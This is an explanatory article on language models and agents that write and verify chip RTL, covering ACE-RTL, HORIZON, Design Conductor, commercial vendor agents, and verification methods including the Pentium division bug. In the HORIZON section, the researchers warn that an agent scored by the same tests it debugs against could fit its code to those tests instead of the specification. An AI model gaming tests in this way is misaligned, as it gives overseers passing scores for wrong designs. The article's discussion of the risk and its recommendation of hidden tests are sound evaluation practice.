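On RTL modification, the generator beat Claude 4 Sonnet by 22 points, and using it instead of Claude in MAGE gave a similar gain. On the other tasks, it led by five points or less. The training examples for modification resemble the benchmark's tasks, and Deng and Pinckney helped create both, which may have made the examples unusually well suited to the test. But Deng and colleagues removed examples that were too similar to the benchmark's problems.

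Most of ACE-RTL's advantage comes from the loop. With five attempts but no feedback, the generator solved 52.6% of the problems that ask for RTL from a description, while the full system solved 96.2%. When Deng and colleagues used Claude as the generator in the same loop, the system still did well, but not as well as with the specialised model.

The loop runs the same tests that decide the final score, an advantage that an engineer starting a new module would not have. In one case, the system used failed tests to infer that a decoder needed an alignment step its specification did not clearly state. Yu and colleagues object that in industry such tests usually don't exist before the RTL is written, and may contain errors when they do. ChipMATE therefore has its second model write its own reference.

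### Cost and confidentiality

Small models are cheaper to run, but the saving matters less for chip design than for many other uses. *David vs. Goliath* (Shankar, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) estimates that refining a medium-sized chip with GPT-4 would cost $15,000 to $45,000. That is small beside the budget of most chip projects, and cheaper general models have appeared since. The energy saving is proportionally larger. For a request with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output, the paper cites 7.24 watt-hours for GPT-4o-mini and 0.55 for a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

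Shankar and colleagues tested four small general models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on CVDP and gave them up to five rounds of correction. The 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 raised its pass rate on improving existing RTL from 21% to 51%, above o4-mini's 45% with the same help. On the four other kinds of coding task, no small model passed more than 2% of the problems with this help, while o4-mini passed 13% to 24%.

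Improvement tasks start from a complete design, which may explain why even the 1.7-billion-parameter model passed 30% of them. Small models also did well on questions about code. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, matched o4-mini's 82% on questions about RTL and scored 92% on questions about testbenches, where o4-mini scored 96%. A company could give such questions to a small model and send harder work to a larger one.

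For some circuits, changing what the model writes saves more than making the model smaller. The Verilog for a 512-bit memory with error correction takes about 44,000 tokens, but a compact description that a program can expand into the same Verilog takes 69 tokens. For such memories, *Learn the Interface, Not the Implementation* (2026) found that the form of the output affected correctness and energy use more than the training method did. An ordinary program generates all of these designs correctly in six seconds.

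Confidentiality is a stronger argument than cost. Yu and colleagues point out that chip companies treat RTL as valuable intellectual property and often keep their main development servers off outside networks. Engineers working on those servers cannot send code to a commercial model. ACE-RTL as tested would not suit them either, because it sends every failed design to Claude.

A company can run an open model on its own machines without specialising it. Kolpona ran Qwen3.8-27B on a single graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. Fine-tuning lets a model learn from the company's own RTL, which Yu and colleagues consider far better than any public RTL. However, they trained ChipMATE on public data, so its scores do not show how much private code would help. NVIDIA did train ChipNeMo on private code, but the results were mixed and do not settle the question either.

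## Models that run the design tools, from one module to a whole processor

Much of the success of ACE-RTL and Kolpona came from a loop in which the model wrote code, tools tested it, and the model tried again. A language model in such a loop is called an agent. Synthesis, placement and routing tools also take typed commands and report their results as text, so an agent can in principle take a design from a description to a finished layout.

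### The agent loop

A language model uses a compiler by writing a command, which an ordinary program executes. The program then adds the compiler's output to the model's next input. In the first round, the model writes a Verilog file and a command to compile it. If the compiler finds an error, its log gives the line number, and the model edits that line. Once the code compiles, the model writes a command to simulate it.

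Take the faulty counter from earlier, which restarts on `cnt >= 10`. It compiles, but the testbench prints an error. That message may not reveal the cause, so the agent looks at the waveform, the simulator's record of every signal over time. Reduced to one column per clock tick, the relevant part is:

```
tick       8    9   10   11
expected   8    9    0    1
cnt        8    9   10    0
```

The first difference appears at tick 10, which points to the condition that should have reset the count at 9. The model changes the condition to `cnt == 9` and simulates again.

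An acceptance rule then determines whether to keep the new version. The simplest rule requires every test to pass, but a rule can also require a formal proof or a minimum clock speed. If a change fails, the program can restore the last accepted version so that later changes don't build on a bad one.

Krishna and colleagues report that the waveform file for a large design can reach hundreds of gigabytes, far more than a model can read. Their agent converts the file into a table and writes short Python scripts to search it.

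### HORIZON

In June 2026, NVIDIA researchers used this loop to complete every benchmark suite they tried. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes HORIZON, an agent that keeps each design in git, which programmers use to record versions of their code. A person writes one document with the goal, background knowledge, tests and acceptance rule. A set-up agent turns the document into scripts and instructions, and from then on nobody intervenes.

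In each iteration, the agent proposes a change Δ to the current files w, and an evaluator E runs the tools:

y = E(w ⊕ Δ)

Here w ⊕ Δ stands for the files with the change applied, and y for the logs and test results they produce. The acceptance rule A turns y into 1 or 0. If A(y) = 1, git stores the changed files as the new version. Otherwise, the files stay as they were, and the agent can consult a record of the failed attempt. In the experiments, A(y) was 1 when the benchmark's own tests passed. AlphaEvolve and ABCEvo had already improved software in a similar way.

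HORIZON used GPT-5.3, a general model, without further training. The table shows how many problems had passed after the first iteration, how many iterations the agent needed to reach 100%, and how many tokens it used.

| Task | Passed after first iteration (%) | Iterations to reach 100% | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval v2 | 86.2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| RTLLM v2 | 78.0 | 2 | 1.3 |
| ChipBench | 20.0 | 5 | 2.8 |
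| CVDP: complete unfinished RTL | 3.2 | 82 | 56.0 |
| CVDP: write RTL from a description | 19.2 | 24 | 38.0 |
| CVDP: modify existing RTL | 10.9 | 36 | 23.7 |
| CVDP: reuse existing modules | 9.1 | 14 | 9.1 |
| CVDP: improve existing RTL | 0.0 | 24 | 21.6 |
| CVDP: write test inputs | 47.8 | 32 | 32.2 |
| CVDP: write a checker | 3.8 | 19 | 14.2 |
| CVDP: write assertions | 79.1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| CVDP: fix a bug | 25.7 | 13 | 8.8 |

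Across all suites, 47.8% of the problems passed after the first iteration. One ChipBench problem never passed, but Yu and colleagues count it as solved because its description contradicts its tests. The agent used 209.9 million tokens in total. About 91% were input tokens that the model's provider had already processed and stored, which made them much cheaper.

The first-iteration figures don't measure how well GPT-5.3 writes Verilog. Only three of the 94 completion problems had passed by then, yet the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 34% of them with a single answer. Yu and colleagues explain that the agent could leave much of its work for later iterations. On checkers, the pass rate then rose at a nearly constant pace, as it would if the agent worked on a few problems at a time. So the 82 iterations probably don't mean that any one design needed 82 attempts.

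Token counts are a better measure of effort. The agent used about 13,000 tokens per VerilogEval problem, 270,000 per checker and 600,000 per RTL completion problem. Checkers had been among the hardest tasks for models that answer only once, but with feedback the agent used less than half as many tokens on each checker as on each completion problem.

Yu and colleagues say their result does not mean that agents have solved hardware design. Their main worry is that the agent sees detailed logs from the same tests that decide its score, so it can fit the code to those tests instead of the specification. If a testbench resets a counter only once, at the start, an agent could get every later reset wrong and still score 100%. They recommend using one set of tests for debugging and a hidden set for the final score, as SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, does.

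The acceptance rule also determines when the agent stops. When HORIZON wrote test inputs, all of its answers passed the benchmark, but on average they exercised 97.9% of each design. Some parts remained untested because the agent stopped as soon as its answer passed.

An agent can run dozens of iterations when each simulation is short. To improve a circuit's power, speed or area, however, it may have to wait for synthesis, placement and routing after each change, which Yu and colleagues expect to take days or weeks for some designs. At one day per iteration, 82 iterations would take nearly three months.

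### Tools that make a model worse

Access to tools does not guarantee better code. In March 2026, Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde tested several general models on CVDP's agent problems (*Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation*). Without tools, a model received all the relevant files at once and wrote its answer. With tools, a model running as a simple agent had to find the files itself, edit them with typed commands, and choose when to compile, simulate and stop.

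Yubeaton and colleagues then gave some of the models more structured instructions. The agent had to read every file, write a plan, make only the planned changes and check the result. In the last variant, they also gave the agent Yosys and Verilator, which flags suspicious Verilog code. The table shows first-attempt pass rates in per cent.

| Model | No tools | Simple agent | Structured instructions | More tools as well |
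|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4 | 42.4 | 47.6 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.0 | 45.7 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.7 | 43.5 | – | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 34.1 | 21.7 | 25.0 | 23.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 27.2 | 28.3 | 27.2 | 28.3 |
| MiniMax | 23.9 | 23.6 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.4 | 16.3 | 20.7 | 22.8 |

The simple agent made Kimi much worse and Gemini 3.1 Pro moderately worse, but it improved GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. These results are more mixed than the study's conclusion that simple agents often make models worse. The study based that conclusion partly on a comparison between the agents' scores and scores on CVDP's single-answer problems, which are different problems.

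Many failures had little to do with hardware. Kimi's runs crashed 39% of the time with the simple agent and 25% with structured instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's crash rate fell from 9.1% to 1.7% with the same change. The instructions brought Gemini 3.1 Pro back to the score it got without tools, but Kimi still scored nine points lower with tools than without them. The extra tools, which do not test the design's behaviour, added little.

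With the simple agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran a simulation in 27% of its successful runs and only 8% of its failed ones. Simulation may have helped, though the model may also have simulated more often on problems it already understood. GLM-4.7 simulated in 97% of its runs and compiled about six times per run, with almost no improvement. Yubeaton and colleagues suspect it repeated the commands without making good use of the results.

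GPT-5.3 Codex passed fewer than half of these problems, while HORIZON reached 100% on its suites with a closely related model. Both the problems and the feedback differed. The agents in the March study had to judge for themselves whether a design was finished. HORIZON, like ACE-RTL, kept going until the scoring tests passed, and using that method on a new chip would require someone to supply such tests first.

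### A processor in twelve hours

A good reference for a processor often exists before anyone writes the RTL. RISC-V is an open instruction set, a published list of the instructions a processor must carry out and what each does. Its simulator, Spike, can run any RISC-V program and record the correct result of every instruction. Verkor gave its agent, Design Conductor, access to Spike and asked it to build a processor called VerCore.

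The 219-word request was for a 32-bit processor with multiplication and a five-stage pipeline. The stages fetch an instruction, decode it, compute a result, read or write memory, and store the result in a register. They work on different instructions at the same time, so ideally one instruction finishes every clock cycle. The request set a maximum average of 1.5 cycles per instruction and a target clock speed of 1.6 GHz. It also specified when inputs would arrive within a cycle, which tools to use and how to test the design.

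Krishna and colleagues report that the agent next wrote a design proposal covering each stage and the situations in which an instruction must wait for an earlier one. Another instance of the model reviewed the plan for the multiplier by tracing seven scenarios one clock tick at a time. It raised two major concerns and approved the plan.

Design Conductor then wrote each module and its testbench, and repaired the module until its tests passed. For the complete processor, it built a larger testbench that ran the same program on the Verilog design and on Spike and compared their registers and memory accesses.

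One of these comparisons exposed a serious bug. Spike's third register write put the hexadecimal value 3224 into register 2, but VerCore's put 300c into register 5. The agent converted the waveform into a table of 403 signals and followed the instructions through the pipeline. The instruction at address 2008 was a jump to 2020. By the time the processor carried out the jump, it had already fetched the next instruction, at 200c. VerCore should have discarded, or flushed, that instruction, but its flush logic did not work, so the instruction ran and overwrote a register.

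This is a typical hardware bug. Each instruction worked on its own, and the error appeared only when a jump and the instruction behind it were in the pipeline together. The agent traced the fault to the flush logic and kept repairing the design until every test program gave the same results as Spike.

The agent then worked on speed, using OpenROAD, a free set of programs that turns RTL into a layout. After each run, it read the timing report, found the slowest path and changed the RTL. It produced layouts for versions that lost one clock cycle whenever the program branched and for versions that lost two. The one-cycle version had more logic on its slowest path but performed best overall. The agent also designed a four-stage multiplier that could run at 2.57 GHz on its own.

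After twelve hours, VerCore met timing at 1.48 GHz, 7.5% below the 1.6 GHz target. It scored 3,261 on CoreMark, a standard test of how quickly a processor completes a set of small tasks. Krishna and colleagues compare this to the Intel Celeron SU2300, a 1.2 GHz processor that they date to 2011. They stopped the agent at a fixed token budget, so it might have come closer to the target with more time.

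### How much VerCore proves

VerCore is a textbook design, a five-stage pipeline like those students build in computer architecture courses, and the agent handled branches the same way as the original MIPS processor of the 1980s. Many RISC-V processor designs are also public, so the models inside Design Conductor have probably trained on several. The agent may therefore have reproduced designs it had already seen. Krishna and colleagues dismiss this objection as specious, but VerCore alone doesn't rule it out.

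No factory could make the layout that Verkor describes as ready for tape-out, because the agent used ASAP7. Universities created this design kit for research, and it models a plausible 7-nanometre process that no real production line uses. The 1.48 GHz figure is therefore an estimate for a hypothetical process. The layout also leaves out the caches, the fast memories that hold a processor's instructions and data, which take up a large part of most real processors.

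Writing the short request took skill. When it left out the limit of 1.5 ticks per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a processor that was much slower at branches. Given the limit, the agent added a counter to its testbench and checked the average against it. Krishna and colleagues conclude that a specification has to be tight and measurable, so whoever writes it must already know what tends to go wrong.

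The agent also made mistakes that an experienced engineer would avoid. It once reasoned that fewer dependent lines of Verilog would give a shorter path through the chip, as if the code were a program running line by line. It corrected itself after seeing the timing report, but this used more tokens. Krishna and colleagues write that a project of this kind takes many tens of billions of tokens, roughly a hundred times what HORIZON used on all its benchmarks. If the average price were 50 cents per million, 20 billion tokens would cost $10,000. That is little compared with engineers' salaries, but larger designs would cost more. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec*, computing needs rise faster than a design's complexity, and a chip ready for production would still need five to ten experts to guide the agent.

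The paper's title calls VerCore "Linux-capable", but Krishna and colleagues report no attempt to start Linux on it. Linux on RISC-V normally relies on interrupts, atomic instructions (which let programs share memory safely) and virtual memory, none of which appear in the request. The tests they name are CoreMark and MD5 (a small program that computes file fingerprints), neither of which needs an operating system.

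Verkor planned to show VerCore running on an FPGA at DAC, the main design-automation conference, in July 2026. An FPGA is a chip with reconfigurable logic and wiring, so engineers can test a design in hardware without manufacturing it. The demonstration would be better evidence than simulation, particularly if the processor started Linux.

### Verkor's later designs

Results from a second version of the agent better address the objection about training data. In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) combined a redesigned agent with models released in April and reported four new designs in May. The largest, VerTQ, speeds up language models. A language model stores intermediate results for every token it has processed, and VerTQ reduces the storage they need by a factor of 4.3 using a Google method called TurboQuant. Krishna and colleagues know of no other hardware for TurboQuant,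 so the agent probably had no existing design to copy.

The agent worked on VerTQ for 80 hours, starting from the TurboQuant papers, a software version and a request about a page long. It chose the architecture, wrote and tested the RTL, and fitted the design to a large FPGA with a 125 MHz clock. The design contains 5,129 floating-point arithmetic units. During testing, the agent found that its circuit for computing exponentials was too inaccurate for some inputs, and replaced the formula with a more precise one.

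VerTQ is far more original than VerCore, but its tests were limited. The agent checked it in simulation using data from a real language model, but with only 64 tokens of context because Verkor had too few simulation servers. Krishna and colleagues say they could test longer contexts, such as 32,000 tokens, with more servers. The request also excluded all error handling, which a commercial chip would need.

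The other designs show how much the request can contribute. The request for an encryption circuit said that the FPGA structure would be too slow at 7 nanometres and that the agent should divide it into many pipeline stages. Krishna and colleagues nevertheless highlight that the agent chose different structures for the FPGA and 7-nanometre versions. For a network switch, an engineer specified the new function in detail, down to the number of adders. The request for a floating-point adder was much shorter. The agent tested its design on 918,000 inputs and reached 896 MHz against a target of 800 MHz, faster than the FPGA maker's own version.

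Human review had become the main bottleneck by this point. The agent could also take 20 minutes to answer a simple question about a design, because it rechecked the whole codebase first. Sometimes it proposed complicated changes to the RTL when a small change to a tool's script would have been enough.

### Processors that reached silicon

At least two processors from earlier AI projects have been manufactured, although both are much simpler than a modern commercial chip. In the 2023 Chip-Chat project, an engineer at New York University designed an eight-bit processor in conversation with GPT-4. The model wrote the Verilog, while the engineer guided the architecture, ran the tools and reported errors to the model, most of which an agent now does. The design was sent for manufacture on a 130-nanometre process through Tiny Tapeout, the shared-chip project that also supplies NotSoTiny's problems.

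The other is the first processor in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' QiMeng series, a 32-bit RISC-V design made on a 65-nanometre process. The finished chip ran Linux at about the speed of an Intel 80486SX from 1991. The design took under five hours, according to Tom's Hardware. A learning program, not a language model, inferred the processor's logic from examples of inputs and correct outputs, so the chip is good evidence for automated design in general but not for models that write Verilog.

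VerCore's estimated speed is much higher than that of the Chip-Chat or QiMeng designs. But those designs followed a real factory's rules and were made into working hardware, which has not yet happened with Verkor's published designs.

### What the EDA companies sell

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens all promoted their own agents in 2026. Downing (2026) points out in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that these agents all depend on older tools. The agent plans the work and interprets the results, but the established software still runs the simulation, proves the property or produces the layout.

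Cadence's main agent is ChipStack. Cadence (2026) announced a more autonomous version that it says reads a specification, writes RTL, plans the verification and chooses its next step after each result. It runs tests on Cadence's Xcelium simulator and proofs in Jasper, the company's formal verification tool. Engineers can inspect the work and step in. Cadence also offers separate agents for physical layout, analogue circuits, and circuit boards and packaging.

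In July, Synopsys (2026) introduced an agent that manages verification. It breaks the specification into goals, writes a test plan, and assigns work to other agents and tools until the tests have exercised enough of the design. It also searches for the causes of failures. For analogue circuits, Synopsys's agents run simulations and generate the layout with the company's Custom Compiler. Customers were still evaluating these products at the time. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that a platform with seven specialised agents should be generally available by the end of the year.

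Siemens puts more emphasis on checking. Its Fuse agents test their decisions against conventional physics-based tools as they work, according to *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (Burke, 2026). One use is library characterisation, which measures the delay and power of every standard cell under many conditions. Burke, an analyst whose firm advises technology companies, considers this checking the most credible answer so far to engineers' doubts, but notes that Siemens's agents cover less of the design process than its rivals' do.

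Cadence's and Synopsys's autonomy labels are hard to compare because each company rated its own product and neither label comes with a public test. I-Connect007 reports that Synopsys's scale runs from single agents that carry out one step (level 2) to agents that make decisions on their own (level 5). Synopsys (2026) gave level 4 to a design and verification system it demonstrated in March, while Cadence assigns level 5 to its new ChipStack.

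The EDA companies also disagree about how much specialisation a model needs. In All About Industries' *Agentive AI in EDA*, Siemens argues that general agents cannot reliably configure chip-design tools, because public training data contains little of the necessary experience. Verkor's results weaken that argument, because its agent, which runs on general models with an added knowledge base, operated both OpenROAD and an FPGA maker's commercial tools. However, those tools are well documented in public, unlike a company's internal scripts and settings.

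Cadence has since fine-tuned its own models, called Maestro, to run its agents. The company claims up to 30% better results than a general model and up to five times the token efficiency (Downing, 2026, *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models built to run specialized chip design*). Customers can run Maestro on their own machines and train it further on their own designs. Synopsys instead signed a multi-year agreement in September with OpenAI, a developer of general models, for a product called GPT-Synopsys (Synopsys, 2026).

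All the published speed figures come from the vendors or from customers they quote. Cadence claims that ChipStack makes RTL validation more than 40 times faster and cuts a five-week cycle to less than a day. Synopsys claims a speedup of up to 50 times for its verification agent, but describes the baseline only as traditional workflows without its agent technology. Synopsys doesn't give the design's size, the number of engineers or the computing power used.

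The figures from customers are more modest. In a press release from Cadence, Altera reports a roughly tenfold reduction in verification effort "in some areas". Tenstorrent tried ChipStack for three months on three blocks and cut verification time by up to a factor of four, according to a release reprinted by CIMdata. Burke reports that in early results, Synopsys workflows under evaluation at AMD shortened debugging cycles by 25–40%, which makes debugging 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. These figures measure different tasks, so they don't contradict the larger claims, but they are probably closer to what a company can expect today.

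Making verification 40 times faster would make a chip project only about twice as fast if verification takes half the time and everything else stays the same. The project would still need 0.5 + 0.5/40, or about 51%, of its original time.

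## Why verification takes half of a chip project

No engineer or agent can test a design on every possible input, even when the design is small. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, because each number can take 2³² values. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 585,000 years, or seven months if a million computers shared the work.

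Registers make the problem worse, because a circuit's behaviour depends on its stored values as well as its inputs. Each flip-flop can double the number of cases, so a single 32-bit register can multiply them by 4.3 billion. Some cases also take a long time to reach. A 32-bit counter that starts at 0 and fails only when it wraps around must run for 4.3 billion clock cycles before the error appears.

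Engineers therefore test a tiny fraction of the cases and try to prove some of the rest correct. Both approaches have gaps, and one of the most expensive errors that engineers missed was in a divider.

### The Pentium division bug

Intel's Pentium processor, which went on sale in 1993, sometimes divided incorrectly. For 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, it gave 1.3337 instead of 1.3338.

Intel's previous processor, the 486, computed one bit of the quotient per clock cycle. The Pentium computed two at a time, using a table of 2,048 cells. *Intel's $475 million error* (Shirriff, 2024) explains that the divider uses the leading bits of the divisor and the current remainder to choose a cell, which supplies the next digit of the quotient. The digit can be slightly too large, because the divider allows negative digits and can correct the excess in the next step. But five cells that should have held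 a 2 held a 0, and the divider can't recover from an error that big.

About one in 9 billion random divisions gives a wrong answer, because the divider reaches one of these cells only after an unlikely series of intermediate results. A simulation that checked 1,000 random divisions a second would take an average of more than 100 days to find an error. A 66 MHz Pentium, at about 40 clock cycles per division, would take an hour and a half.

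Intel's own testers found the error in May 1994, and the company quietly corrected the design. In October, the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed wrong results in his research on prime numbers and alerted others. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could convince it that they needed the accuracy. In December, IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, and a week later Intel offered to replace every faulty chip. Intel's 1994 annual report records a pretax charge of $475 million for the replacements and write-offs.

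The error probably affected very few people. Intel estimated that a typical user would see it once in 27,000 years. IBM, which had a competing processor, said it could happen every few days. Shirriff mostly agrees with Intel and believes that only Nicely noticed the error in actual use. But anyone could enter a division known to fail and get the same wrong answer every time, which made the problem hard for Intel to play down.

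The cause is disputed. Intel said a script left out five entries when it transferred the table to the chip. Shirriff examined the circuit under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. The pattern of missing entries matches a mistake in the mathematics defining the edge of the table's used region, so he concludes that the table itself was wrong. Catching these two possible mistakes would have required different methods.

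### Random tests, coverage and assertions

Constrained random simulation, the usual way to test RTL, depends heavily on the limits that engineers set for the random inputs. Suppose a program tests the decade counter and sets `rst` to 1 on half of all ticks. After a reset, the counter reaches 9 only if nine ticks in a row pass without another reset, which happens once in 512 attempts. A counter that runs to 999 would practically never get there. The engineer can make resets rarer with a line of SystemVerilog:

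```verilog
constraint c { rst dist {1 := 1, 0 := 999}; }
```

This sets `rst` to 1 on average once every thousand ticks, so the longer counter reaches 999 in 37% of attempts. The method works well when the engineer has some idea of where errors might be, but otherwise finding a rare case like the Pentium's depends on luck.

Coverage measures help engineers find what the tests have missed. Line coverage is the share of the code's lines that ran during the tests, and branch coverage is the share of condition outcomes that occurred. For functional coverage, engineers list situations they want to see, such as a reset at each of a decade counter's ten digits, and the simulator records which ones occurred. The list can't include everything, since even six decade counters have a million combinations of digits.

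A design can reach full coverage and still be wrong. The faulty counter that restarts on `cnt >= 10` reaches 100% line and branch coverage in one round of eleven ticks, and the error goes unnoticed unless something checks the output. Code coverage also can't reveal a feature the designer forgot, because the missing feature has no lines to run. The Pentium's engineers could have recorded which table cells the tests used. But if Shirriff is right, they believed the five faulty cells were outside the used region, so they would have had no reason to worry when no test reached them.

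An assertion is a rule that the simulator checks on every tick. This one requires the counter to restart after 9:

```verilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) cnt == 9 && !rst |=> cnt == 0);
```

The symbol `|=>` means that if the left side is true on one tick, the right side must be true on the next. The faulty counter breaks the rule as soon as it goes from 9 to 10, so the engineer learns exactly when and where the error occurred. In a large design without assertions, a wrong value can pass through many blocks before reaching an output that the testbench checks.

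An assertion checks only what its author thought of. A counter stuck at 0 satisfies this assertion because `cnt` never reaches 9. In simulation, an assertion also needs an input that triggers the error. An assertion that the Pentium's divider must never read an unused cell would have been a good one, but random tests would have violated it only once in billions of divisions.

### Proofs and their limits

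Formal verification avoids this problem by reasoning about all inputs at once. The simplest 32-bit adder works like addition on paper, from right to left. At each position, it adds two bits and the carry from the position before, which gives eight possible cases. If all eight produce the right sum and carry, then each position is right whenever the carry coming into it is right. Checking 32 positions takes 32 × 8 = 256 cases instead of 2⁶⁴. Faster adders are harder to verify because their structure is more complicated, and multipliers are much harder still.

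Equivalence checking uses such reasoning to compare the RTL with the netlist. The tool usually pairs each register in one version with its counterpart in the other. It then compares only the logic between registers, which has no memory, so the method works even on very large designs. The comparison gets harder when synthesis has moved registers or restructured the arithmetic.

The proof does not show that the original version was right. Comparing the finished circuit with the intended table would have exposed the missing entries if Intel's account of the Pentium bug is correct. If Shirriff's is correct, the table itself was already wrong and the circuit matched it, so the circuit would have passed the comparison.

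Model checking can find that kind of mistake because it tests a design against a stated property rather than against another version of it. In the basic method, the tool starts from the state after reset and adds every state the design can reach in one tick, for every possible input. It repeats this until no new states appear. For the correct decade counter, it stops at ten states, none above 9, which proves that the count never exceeds 9. If the property fails, the tool gives the engineer a sequence of inputs that violates it.

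The number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the design, a problem called state explosion. A decade counter has ten states, so two independent counters have 100 combined states, and ten have 10 billion. A design with 300 flip-flops, fewer than the 320 in ten 32-bit registers, can have 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

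Modern tools describe huge sets of states with formulas instead of listing them. This helps a great deal, but some designs are still too complex to check fully. Bounded model checking covers only a fixed number of ticks after reset. With a limit of 100 ticks, it would miss an error that occurs only when a counter wraps after 999. Engineers also shrink memories, remove parts of the design or restrict the inputs to make a proof manageable, but excluding inputs that the real chip will receive can hide an error.

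The Pentium's divider is well suited to a proof about a single step. The remainder's magnitude must stay within 8/3 times the divisor, or later digits can't correct it. If every step that starts inside this range also ends inside it, no division can go wrong in this way, however many steps it takes. The five faulty cells cause some steps that start inside the range to end outside it. In 1996, researchers published a form of model checking for dividers of this type, and Intel later used formal verification extensively on its processors.

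### Emulation

A processor also has to run software, which takes far more clock ticks than a simulator can run in a practical amount of time. A billion ticks take one second on a finished 1 GHz chip, but 11.6 days if a simulator runs a large chip at 1,000 ticks a second.

An emulator runs the design on reconfigurable hardware, such as a large set of FPGAs. At a million ticks a second, the same billion ticks would take 17 minutes, which is fast enough to start an operating system and run real programs. In April, Siemens (2026) announced that its hardware had run trillions of ticks of NVIDIA chip designs in days.

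A 1 GHz chip runs a trillion clock cycles in under 20 minutes, so even an emulation of that length covers only a short stretch of its working life. An emulator also has its own gate and wire delays, so it gives little evidence of whether the manufactured chip will meet its timing, and it normally leaves out the analogue parts. Engineers can see fewer internal signals in an emulator than in a simulator, so they often reproduce a failure in simulation to find its cause.

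A chip can fail even after passing all these checks. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* attributes such failures to interactions between parts that different teams checked separately, such as firmware and power management. For example, a block may work correctly and the software start properly in emulation, but the product fails when the block loses power while the software is using it. Engineers can miss this failure because they write tests and properties only for situations they have considered.

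### What the 2026 survey found

The usual evidence for how long verification takes is a survey that Siemens commissions from Wilson Research Group every two years. The 2026 edition had 604 participants, 320 from chip projects and 284 who worked on FPGA designs. Siemens EDA, the company's chip-tool business, reports that verification took an average of 49% of project time for chips and 51% for FPGA designs. An FPGA design needs no masks, so the cost of a new mask set can't be the only reason verification takes so long.

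Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that 75% of projects were behind schedule in 2024, up from about two thirds in earlier years. In 2026, 98% of FPGA participants said that at least one significant bug had escaped into production. FPGA teams can usually load a corrected design into the same device, but a chip team may need another production round, known as a respin.

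The share of chip participants whose first silicon was good enough for production has fallen in every survey since 2020. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives the earlier figures, and the last column follows Siemens's current description of how it found participants.

| Survey | First-silicon success (%) | Source of participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32 | Industry lists |
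| 2022 | 24 | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14.4 | Sample provider |
| 2026 | 5 | Sample provider |

Logic and functional errors remain a major cause of respins. Survey participants in 2026 also reported problems with firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing. For the 2022 survey, SemiWiki lists logic errors first, analogue faults second and power consumption third. Better RTL would not prevent all of these problems.

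Some of the logic errors begin with the specification. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that, in the 2024 survey, 70% of respins involved design errors caused by specification changes. Even a model that implements its specification perfectly will produce the wrong chip if that specification is outdated.

Schirrmeister also said that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. They budget for a first version that can't go into production, so a low success rate partly reflects a choice to get silicon early and correct it. Matt Graham of Cadence described customers going from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without a matching increase in staff, which leaves less time to check each chip.

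### How much weight the survey can bear

Siemens sells verification tools, so it benefits if verification looks like a crisis. Flaherty reports that a Siemens executive called the 2024 result "astonishing and shocking" while presenting the company's new verification products. Siemens also wrote the survey questions and analysed the answers, though according to Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), the company left its account team's customer list out of the sample to avoid bias.

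If all 320 chip participants answered the question, 5% is 16 people. Chance alone could move the percentage by about two and a half points either way, which is too little to explain a fall from 14.4%. A change in who took part, such as a larger share of processor and AI accelerator projects, could explain more of the fall.

The method of finding participants also changed. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says the survey used industry lists until 2022 and a sample provider from 2024, and warns against comparing exact figures across the change. The new method seems to have brought in more people responsible for whole systems, who may count firmware or power problems that a verification engineer would leave out. So the fall from 24% to 14.4% may be partly due to the change in method.

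On this account, the 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same method, so the fall to 5% is easier to trust. But according to Siemens EDA's report on the 2024 survey, those participants also came from industry lists. If so, the method changed after the 2024 survey, and the change affects the most recent fall instead. Some questions in 2024 also had unusually many missing answers.

Harry Foster, the chief scientist for verification at Siemens, suggests that success has declined because chips now combine more software, processors and safety requirements, but he says the study does not show that any one factor is the cause. The estimate that verification takes half of a project is better supported, because the figures for chips and FPGA designs are so similar. However, it is an average of what participants remember or estimate, not of measured hours.

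### What free RTL would save

Amdahl's law, which computer designers use to estimate the benefit of speeding up one part of a program, also applies roughly to a chip project. If a task takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The survey figures above don't give a separate share for writing RTL, but suppose it takes a fifth of the work. A model that makes this task ten times faster would then make the whole project 1/(0.8 + 0.02) ≈ 1.22 times faster. If writing RTL took no time at all, the project would be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times faster, so speeding up the writing further would help very little.

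Generating RTL saves less time if engineers already write some blocks while colleagues verify finished ones. The saving also depends on the quality of the code. If a project spends 50% of its time on verification, 20% on writing RTL and 30% on everything else, generating the RTL instantly would cut the total to 80% of the original time. But if the generated code took 40% longer to verify, verification would grow to 70% of the original time, and the project would take as long as before.

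A model that prevents respins could save a lot of time even if it doesn't speed up RTL writing. If writing RTL took no time at all, a two-year project would be just under five months shorter. Two respins add about four to five and a half months for manufacturing alone, at 8 to 12 weeks each, plus the time to find the errors, correct them and verify the design again.

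## Whether models can take over verification

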